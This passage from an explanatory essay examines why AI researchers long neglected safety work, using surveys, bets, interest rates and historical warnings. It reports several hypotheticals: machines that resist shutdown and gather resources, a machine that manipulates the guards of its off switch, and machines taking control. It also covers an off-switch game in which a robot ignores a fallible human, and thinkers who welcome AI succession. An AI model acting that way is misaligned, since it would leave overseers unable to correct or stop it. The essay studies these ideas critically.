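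A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The second group's answers implied a wait twice as long as the first group's.

| How the researchers arrived at the figure | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
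|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents give years for fixed probabilities | 17 |
| All tasks, both wordings combined | 24 |
| All tasks, respondents give probabilities for fixed years | 34 |
| All occupations, both wordings combined | 93 |

The difference between 17 and 34 years doesn't prove that the respondents hadn't thought about the date. Someone who has thought carefully might give a 40% chance by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2060. Their probability rises by only one point a year, so a question that shifts their answers by ten points moves their 50% date by a decade. Wide uncertainty could explain much of the doubling, but it less easily explains a gap of 69 years between the answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing. Many respondents had probably never worked out what they believed about the date.

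The researchers' answers about danger were steadier than their answers about dates. Across several wordings, the median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was always 5% or 10%. Researchers may have a more settled view of the danger than of the date. But people may also write 5% when they think something is unlikely and don't want to rule it out.

Even the most distant forecast is not very reassuring, because the respondents who gave 2116 for the automation of all occupations also gave a 10% chance that it would happen by 2037, only fourteen years after the survey.

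### Bets and savings

Bets are harder to fake than survey answers. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Because Yudkowsky could not collect if he won, Caplan paid him $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive on that date.

The bet amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above roughly 35%. That is a strong belief, but a $100 bet is weak evidence that he held it. He risked his reputation more than his money, because he had agreed to a definite event and date. In December 2022, by contrast, he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a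 fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, a claim that almost no outcome could prove wrong.

Savings involve much larger sums. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who wrote an essay on AI and interest rates at the start of 2023, collected evidence that people do change their plans when they come to expect a longer or shorter life. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills by about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less.

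An AI researcher could sincerely believe the survey's medians and have no reason to change their personal finances. A 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years, times a 5% chance of disaster, is 2.5%, or about 0.1% a year. That is less than the ordinary risk of dying for most people in middle age, and few of them stop paying into a pension because of it. Saving normally would cast doubt on a researcher's stated beliefs only if they claimed much shorter timelines or much greater fears.

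The test is ambiguous even for them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their share of what transformative AI produces to be determined by their wealth when it arrives. These households have a reason to save more, as does someone who expects to lose their job to a machine.

A few people have made investments that are easier to interpret. According to Chow and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he held a short position in 30-year US government bonds, which makes money if long-term interest rates rise. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers reportedly earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the market expected. Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who passes up such trades should ask whether they really have short timelines or only "a belief in a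 belief".

### Interest rates

The essay's main argument was about everyone else's money. If investors expected transformative AI soon, Chow and colleagues argued, long-term interest rates would be much higher. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to pay more. The simplest version of the argument is a standard equation in economics:

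r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to spending that rises or falls. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common definition of an AI-driven economic explosion, gives 31%.

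Nobody is certain of such growth, so Chow and colleagues also built a version in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30%.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043, close to Cotra's revised forecast of 2022 | About 3 points |
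| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

At the end of 2022 the actual rate was 1.6%, below the 2.8% that the model predicts with no transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weakest at detecting the beliefs that matter most for safety work. A 10% chance of powerful AI within twenty years could justify a lot of safety research, but it would raise interest rates by only half a percentage point, which changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide. Interest rates also give almost no information about fear of extinction, because changing the assumed chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the model's predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

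Economists have also found several ways the link between growth and interest rates could fail. Uncertainty about the future makes people save more, which lowers rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the essay, adds that growth might not raise rates if people care mostly about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep making extra money worth having. Expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases, according to the paper. A related objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing".

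A critic of the essay disputed even the part about extinction, arguing that people who fear doom may plan for the futures in which they survive and still have debts, as card players in a losing position plan for the few draws that could save them. People may well behave this way. But they can enjoy money they spend today whether or not the world ends, so a strong enough expectation of doom should still make saving less attractive.

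Real rates have since risen a lot. The 30-year real yield reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three percent real TIPS yields boring but valuable* (2026). The rise since the end of 2022 would cut the price of the long-term bond fund that Chow and colleagues used as an example by roughly 29%, so anyone who made the bet they suggested and held it probably did well.

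The recent rise in long-term yields doesn't show that investors now expect powerful AI soon. Strategists at the bank ING attributed only about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Government deficits are a strong rival explanation. Long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that public debt was driving yields.

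More direct evidence comes from changes in interest rates around the release of new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term US government yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, also found declines using a different measure, their estimates of the long-run real rate. These estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI news.

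So bond investors do seem to react to AI, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. They may expect slower growth in consumption, or see less chance of an extreme outcome. They may think the gains will go to rich households, which save more. Or they may expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, an explanation that *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also defends. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between explanations like these with their data. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that few large investors in 2022 were confident of transformative AI within ten years, but they can't support almost any more detailed claim about what investors believed.

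### Timelines that people hid

Some people who held short timelines kept them private, which suggests that the forecasts were sincere. In the dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom the funder worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They worried that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also seeing that it was dangerous.

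This is one person's memory of a confidential event, and nobody else can easily check it. Secrecy can also make a speaker seem important to the people in the room. But the speakers gave up public credit for being right, and a forecast that outsiders never hear can't attract investors or recruits. The private exercise at Oxford in 2017, with its median of 2034, is further evidence that some insiders expected AI sooner than forecasts published at the time suggested.

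Hiding a timeline may also have reduced the amount of safety work. The advisers could act on their belief themselves, but they couldn't use it to persuade a graduate student to change fields or a donor to give sooner. If they were right to worry that sharing it would attract people to capabilities research, they had to choose between that risk and the risk of less safety work.

About two months after the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy published a report by its researcher Tom Davidson on how quickly AI might take off. The report probably came out then because it took that long to finish, not because Open Philanthropy held it back until short timelines were respectable. Someone who worked on the report's model says that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that Davidson spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results. Open Philanthropy's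 long reports usually took more than a year.

The money spent on building AI is also hard to dismiss as talk. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres, some of it borrowed. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that AI companies were selling more bonds as real borrowing costs reached their highest level in over a decade. The companies will have to repay this debt even if their forecasts are wrong.

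But a data centre can pay for itself by running chatbots and renting computing power to ordinary businesses, so its owner doesn't need to expect AGI. Money that people committed before there was much to sell is better evidence that they expected it. Donors supported OpenAI in 2017, five years before it had a popular product. The founders of AI laboratories also took the prospect of AGI seriously in private emails, where they had no public to impress. At least some of the people who did most to build AI believed their own forecasts of how soon AGI would arrive, whatever effects they thought it would have.

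## Forecasts that contained no danger

A researcher who expects AGI within ten years has no reason to work on safety if they also expect it to turn out well. Herbert Simon seems to have been in this position, since he gave no hint in his 1960 forecast that anyone might lose control of the machines. Three well-known scientists described that danger in print or on the radio between 1951 and 1965, so the idea was not unknown at the time.

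### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing gave two BBC radio talks on intelligent machines in 1951, and *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes both at length. In the first, Turing said that even if people could keep intelligent machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a discussion programme made in Manchester, he expected machines to overtake people soon after they began to think, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

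Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) explained more fully how people could lose control of machines. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener then pointed out that machines work much faster than people, so a machine may have finished before anyone understands what it is doing. If people can't correct it along the way, the outcome depends on the purpose they gave it at the start.

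Wiener thought people were bad at stating their purposes. In a story he retells, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's modern equivalent was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

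In his 1965 paper, I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence usually leave out the condition. In his next sentence, which the blog post *Good 1964* also quotes, Good called it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

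Good's condition is circular. He wanted to learn from the machine how to control it, but people could trust its answer only if they already controlled it. Somebody would have to make the first machine docile without its help, and Good did not say how. As late as 1982, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

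### Why no research programme followed

By the early 1960s, anyone working on AI could easily have heard the warnings. Newspapers covered Wiener's, and *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in Fortune, opened with the fear that machines might overwhelm or destroy their makers. However, one of Wiener's earlier attempts to reach the public failed. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote an essay for The New York Times in 1949 predicting that machines would do what people asked for, even when people should have asked for something else. The editor turned down two drafts, and the essay, *The Machine Age*, sat in MIT's archives until a scholar found it in 2012.

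None of the three men called for a research programme in these texts. Turing offered no remedy, and it isn't clear that he wanted one. Gonçalves reads the radio talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who looked down on machines and on other people. In this reading, Turing hoped that learning machines would turn intellectual work into ordinary work and so spread power more widely. Wiener did want people to worry, but his advice was moral. He told scientists to imagine where their work might lead, and in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Good was mostly trying to get the machine built.

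Wiener also had little influence on the people building AI programs. John McCarthy later wrote that he had coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics, so that he wouldn't have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program that learned to play checkers, did argue with him.

### Machines as tools

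Samuel replied to Wiener in the journal *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. He said its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which it works out by following the programmer's rules. The passage is quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*.

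The simplest reason to think that advanced AI is safe is still that it is a tool. A hammer has no goals, and by this argument a more powerful tool has none either, so if someone uses it to do harm, the user is at fault.

By 1962, Good thought the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do was wearing thin, because programs had begun to find proofs that their programmers would not have thought of. To people who said that a machine couldn't have motives because it felt no pleasure or pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. That behavior makes the missile dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

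Samuel conceded more than he intended when he wrote about subsidiary intentions. Suppose the owner of a bottle factory, an example Wiener used, tells a machine to make as many bottles as possible. The machine will make fewer if someone switches it off, and more if it can get extra glass and electricity. A machine that plans well enough will therefore try to stay on and acquire resources, although nobody asked it to and it has no will in Samuel's sense. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, so agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

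The tool view is more convincing for a program that answers a question and stops than for one that carries out long plans by itself. It also becomes less convincing as machines grow more capable than their users. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 talk, Vernor Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

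Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a draft commentary on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession" and said his fears were largely unjustified because computers had done so much good. But Wiener had warned that the danger would grow as machines became more capable, and twenty years of useful data processing are weak evidence against that. In another draft, Samuel wrote that he feared recent advances in chips would have made Wiener's obsession much worse.

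### The off switch

Many people accept that a machine might misbehave but think this hardly matters because they can always turn it off. They have been right about nearly every machine in history. A computer needs electricity, and a person can cut the supply.

The switch helps only if somebody realises in time that they should use it. Wiener compared people who have complete power to stop a machine but don't know that they should to patients with ataxia, who can't stand up because their muscles work but send back no information about where their limbs are. The owner of the bottle factory in his example could stop production on any day, but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he has a huge stock of bottles he can't sell.

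Good added in 1970 that a clever machine could influence the people who guard the switch. He wrote that it might also have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later imprisoned. A more ordinary risk is that the people in charge may wait too long to switch a system off, even if it does nothing to stop them. If hospitals, banks and power stations depend on the system, switching it off does a lot of harm immediately, so they will want to be very sure before they do it.

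An off switch is a good reason not to fear a single program in a laboratory, but a much weaker one when the system is smarter than its operators and a whole economy relies on it.

### Would smarter machines be kinder?

Good's 1962 essay also contains a more hopeful idea. He wrote that if the first two ultraintelligent machines were American and Russian, they might meet at a summit conference and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine", which he saw as a possible route to world government. He was half joking, and he had just warned that separate machines might come into conflict, but the idea resembles a common hope that very intelligent machines would be wise enough to behave well.

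The serious version of this hope assumes that there are moral truths a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, and that a mind that discovers them will want to act on them. If both assumptions hold, making a machine smarter also makes it morally better, and safety research is mostly a waste of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky believed something like this when he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which helps explain why he was then trying to speed up superintelligence.

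Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A skilled con artist understands what his victims want and how much he will hurt them, and robs them anyway. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds more generally that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People tend to be moved by moral reasons, but they also share emotions that evolved in social animals, and an engineer could build a very capable machine without those emotions.

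Some people make the milder claim that machines would bear no malice. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a machine indifferent to people could still destroy them by competing for the same resources, much as builders destroy an anthill without hating ants.

Philosophers haven't settled whether moral knowledge motivates, so nobody can rule out that smarter machines would be kinder. But to treat the danger as zero, someone would have to be very confident both that smarter machines would know more about morality and that this knowledge would motivate them to act on it.

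### Welcome successors

A few prominent researchers agreed that machines might replace people but did not think this would be a disaster. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but still argued for building them. He thought a virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun would eventually destroy any culture that stood still. A larger and more competent culture could survive larger shocks, which are rarer, so one that grew fast enough had some chance of lasting forever.

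The mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a 1% risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting a thousand centuries is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 0.004%, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth instead halves the risk each century, the risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to only 2%, so the culture has about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

But this is a weak argument for hurrying. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, waiting twenty years adds a risk of 0.002%. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4.99%. Moravec's argument is stronger if we include man-made dangers such as engineered viruses, which Ord considered far more likely, but then it depends on AI reducing those dangers instead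 of adding to them.

Moravec also wanted "our culture" to survive, and was willing to let machines carry it on. Marvin Minsky thought similarly. In his 1994 Scientific American essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he answered that they would, but as our children. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards), said in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for their successors and not resist them. In a 2025 interview he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no central authority that could prevent it, researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will eventually gain the most resources and power.

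Inevitability is no reason to be pleased about something. It also leaves open what the successors will be like, and on this Good's 1970 paper contains the best reply. If machines replaced people and weren't conscious, he wrote, their society might go on in complex and interesting ways, but it would be a "zombie world" with nobody there to be interested. He valued such a world at zero. (He thought this better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery.)

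A person who would happily hand the world to machines still has a reason to care which machines they are, and might want research on whether the machines are conscious and whether their goals are worth having. This overlaps with alignment research, though a believer in succession would probably object to the part that keeps machines obedient. Wiener saw this problem with obedience in 1960, when he compared intelligent machines to slaves and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

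Moravec, Minsky and Sutton had all thought about a machine takeover, but it didn't alarm them because they disagreed with the safety researchers about what is worth preserving.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

A few famous people can't show how common these views are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers and engineers whether they agreed with several of them. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers, a response rate of about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

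Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
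| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, a view Field calls AI as a "controllable tool". They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who agreed with one of the last two statements tended to agree with the other, a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". They were more likely to be safety researchers and to favour caution.

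These are clusters of opinions, and many people hold some from each. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both if the same people answered both questions. Holding both views is sensible, but it doesn't fit a division into two opposing camps.

The averages for safety researchers also rest on very few people, apparently only seven, since every average is a multiple of one-seventh. In this small sample, the safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the academics to expect machines to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups differed far more on whether people could turn such machines off.

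### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. The people who knew these terms least were also the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research.

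Some of the unfamiliarity is only with vocabulary. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. And 41% said they knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, so it is normal for researchers not to know terms from outside their specialty.

The correlation between familiarity and concern is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. This may not mean that ignorance makes people unconcerned, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think it is nonsense. Friends or a supervisor who take the subject seriously could also make a student both better informed and more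 worried.

Field's recruitment method could by itself produce much of the correlation. Suppose safety researchers make up 8% of the sample and score two points higher than everyone else on a five-point scale of familiarity, where the typical spread is 1.3 points. They score about 1.7 points lower than the rest on the statement that risks are overstated. These differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 92%.

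Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by AI researcher Stuart Russell, computer scientist Bill Joy and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the article.

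This is weak evidence against the idea that the sceptics just need to hear the argument. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect. They also read for only five minutes, which is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

### Optimists who still saw danger

In the much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes likelier than bad. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) held both views.

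Someone can expect AI to go well and still see danger in it, just as most people who buy fire insurance expect their house not to burn down. Optimism about AI is therefore poor evidence that someone saw no danger.

Many respondents did doubt the kind of danger that safety researchers worry about most. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field suspects that the sceptics haven't read the safety research.

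Among all respondents, both optimists and pessimists, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The other 42% gave them less, though some presumably still gave them 1% or 2%, which is a lot for human extinction. Seeing little danger could therefore explain why about two in five AI researchers did no safety work. Most of the rest, who reported a substantial danger, did no safety work either.

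## Dangers that seemed too distant or too vague to work on

The 2023 survey suggests that many AI researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades and took the danger seriously, but still decided to work on something else at the time.

Grace and colleagues had respondents read a short version of an argument by Stuart Russell, then asked them three questions about it. Russell warned that a highly capable machine would do precisely what people told it to do, which may differ from what they meant. Of the respondents, 41% called this problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. It was rated harder than other problems in AI by 36% and much harder by 21%. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Researchers surveyed in 2022 had answered similarly.

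A problem that is only as valuable as the others could still deserve more work than it gets. In 2023, 1.5% of papers at the leading conferences were about safety of any kind. That would be a fair share if AI consisted of about seventy equally valuable problems, but far too little if there were only ten. Most respondents seem to have thought it too little, since 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more, up from 49% in 2016.

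In Field's smaller survey, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On the five-point scale, academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Some of the 42% presumably also wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, as a large majority did. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes caused by weaker AI.

Neither survey asked people why they would put the work off. Some may feel the event is too remote to do anything about. Others may see no way to start, or expect that later work will be better informed.

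### Psychological distance

*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) sets out construal-level theory, which seems to fit these answers well. The theory holds that people picture distant events in terms of a few abstract features, mainly why someone would do a thing, and near events in terms of practical details, mainly how. A researcher thinking about 2045 would picture "keeping AI safe", which almost anyone can support, but when thinking about next Monday would picture an unfamiliar literature and an experiment nobody has designed yet. The researcher would therefore call the problem important but not start working on it.

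In the best-known experiment, from 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either "tomorrow" or "next year". Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each activity. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. This is a large effect, meaning that a random person from the "next year" group would have chosen more abstract descriptions than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

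The effect has almost disappeared in larger studies. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), as part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people. The difference shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers the 74% to 52%. Distance in space and low probability had even smaller effects. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a separate project in which 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate with larger samples.

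The theory still has defenders. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply to Calderon and colleagues, attributes their result to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also reports a new study that does find an effect of time. Some of these complaints may be fair, but they don't explain why the other project failed too.

Even the original result would be weak evidence about AI researchers, because the experiment measured which words people chose to describe locking a door, not whether they put anything off. Climate campaigners have often tried to make climate change feel closer, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper on hikers affected by wildfires, finds little evidence that this is enough to change what people do.

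There is much better evidence that people care less about later outcomes. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, a disaster twenty years away counts 38% as much as one today, and Trope and Liberman cite studies in which people discounted losses less steeply than gains. Distance also can't explain the behaviour of people who expected powerful AI very soon, such as Elon Musk, whose company had almost no safety staff.

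Trope and Liberman guess that people get used to leaving the details of an event until it approaches because they usually can't learn them sooner and are often free to decide late. This is sensible for most things, but it fails when preparation takes longer than the time left once the details are clear.

### Hamming's rule

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. But he thought a problem was important only if researchers had "a reasonable attack" on it, however much solving it would matter. In *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk to industrial researchers, he gave the examples of time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because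 nobody had such an attack.

Under this rule, a researcher can believe that misaligned AI would be a disaster and still be right to ignore it. The rule also helps explain why respondents to the 2023 survey called the problem important in the ordinary sense but gave it no special priority at the time.

However, Hamming also said that great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems for which they are still looking for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. So a researcher who invokes his rule to set a problem aside should be able to say what kind of idea they are waiting for. After the Lake Como meeting in 1972, hardly anyone except Donald Michie seems to have kept looking for such an idea. Thinking about important problems doesn't always change what people do. One of the chemists told Hamming that he had thought about the question all summer and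 found it well worthwhile, but hadn't changed his research.

It is also hard to know whether there is a way to work on a problem until somebody competent has spent time looking for one. In 1970, for example, I. J. Good wrote that a clever machine might get round the people guarding its off switch, but he took the idea no further. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley modelled this problem as a simple game in which a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide.

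Act at once: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2

Switch off: 0

Let the person decide: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Waiting is best, because the person will allow the plan only if it is good. A robot that wants what the person wants, but isn't sure what that is, therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about the plan or if the person often makes mistakes. With these numbers, a robot does better to ignore anyone who decides wrongly more than three times in eight.

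Good was a statistician who specialised in this kind of reasoning, and he could have done the calculation in 1970. This is easy to say in hindsight, and an engineer can learn very little from the game about how to build a machine with the right kind of uncertainty. But the game is a reasonable attack in Hamming's sense, and it needed no computer, so people could have worked on at least part of the problem decades before anyone did.

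### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise and overcrowd Mars in hundreds of years, but it wasn't productive to work on that now.

The comparison depends on the problem being "hundreds of years" away. Someone who expects HLMI by 2047 can't use it, because planning for overcrowding on Mars would be reasonable if it were expected within a few decades. Russell later answered that AI was more like a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison is closer to the truth, since companies are trying to build AGI and nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars.

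A better argument for waiting, which also works with shorter timelines, is that researchers who start early have to guess what kind of system they will need to control. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, so most respondents had some reason to fear that safety work on today's systems would become obsolete. Suppose a funder can pay for research now or save the money for ten years, after which each dollar will achieve twice as much. The saved money is useless if AI arrives first. Drawing a straight line between the 2023 survey's estimates of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 gives about a 22% chance of that by 2033.

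Spend now: 1 unit of progress per dollar

Wait ten years: 0.78 × 2 = 1.56 units

The funder should wait. At these odds, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the work's productivity by more than 28%, which is a reasonable assumption.

But the calculation assumes that money can buy research at any time, and some problems have to be solved in order. If a solution takes eight two-year steps, each building on the last, a programme that starts in 2033 will finish in 2049 however much money it has. The funder will also need experienced researchers in 2033, and somebody has to train them first. Toby Ord made a similar case in a 2014 essay on the timing of such work. He accepted that people can't see the details well long before the event, and concluded that early effort should go mostly into things that bring benefits over time, such as building the field, with more of the direct work left until later.

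A researcher also can't save a year of work the way a funder saves money. A year not spent on safety goes to other work, which in an AI laboratory is usually capabilities research that brings powerful AI closer. So the researcher should compare safety work this year with the other work they would do this year, and it hardly matters that safety work will be more productive in 2033.

Russell preferred to compare AI with nuclear fusion. In a passage quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015), he pointed out that fusion researchers treat containment as one of the main problems of their field, and predicted that control would become central to AI in the same way. Fusion researchers have studied containment for decades without a working power station, so it is clearly possible to work on controlling something that doesn't exist yet. But without containment they would have no electricity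 to sell, because the reaction stops if the hot plasma touches the wall and cools. AI companies lack that motive, since a badly aligned AI system might sell very well for years.

Russell also warned against trusting reassuring forecasts. His example was Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But people repeat this story because Rutherford was so wrong, and they have forgotten most of the sceptics who were right. The story shows that such surprises can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often.

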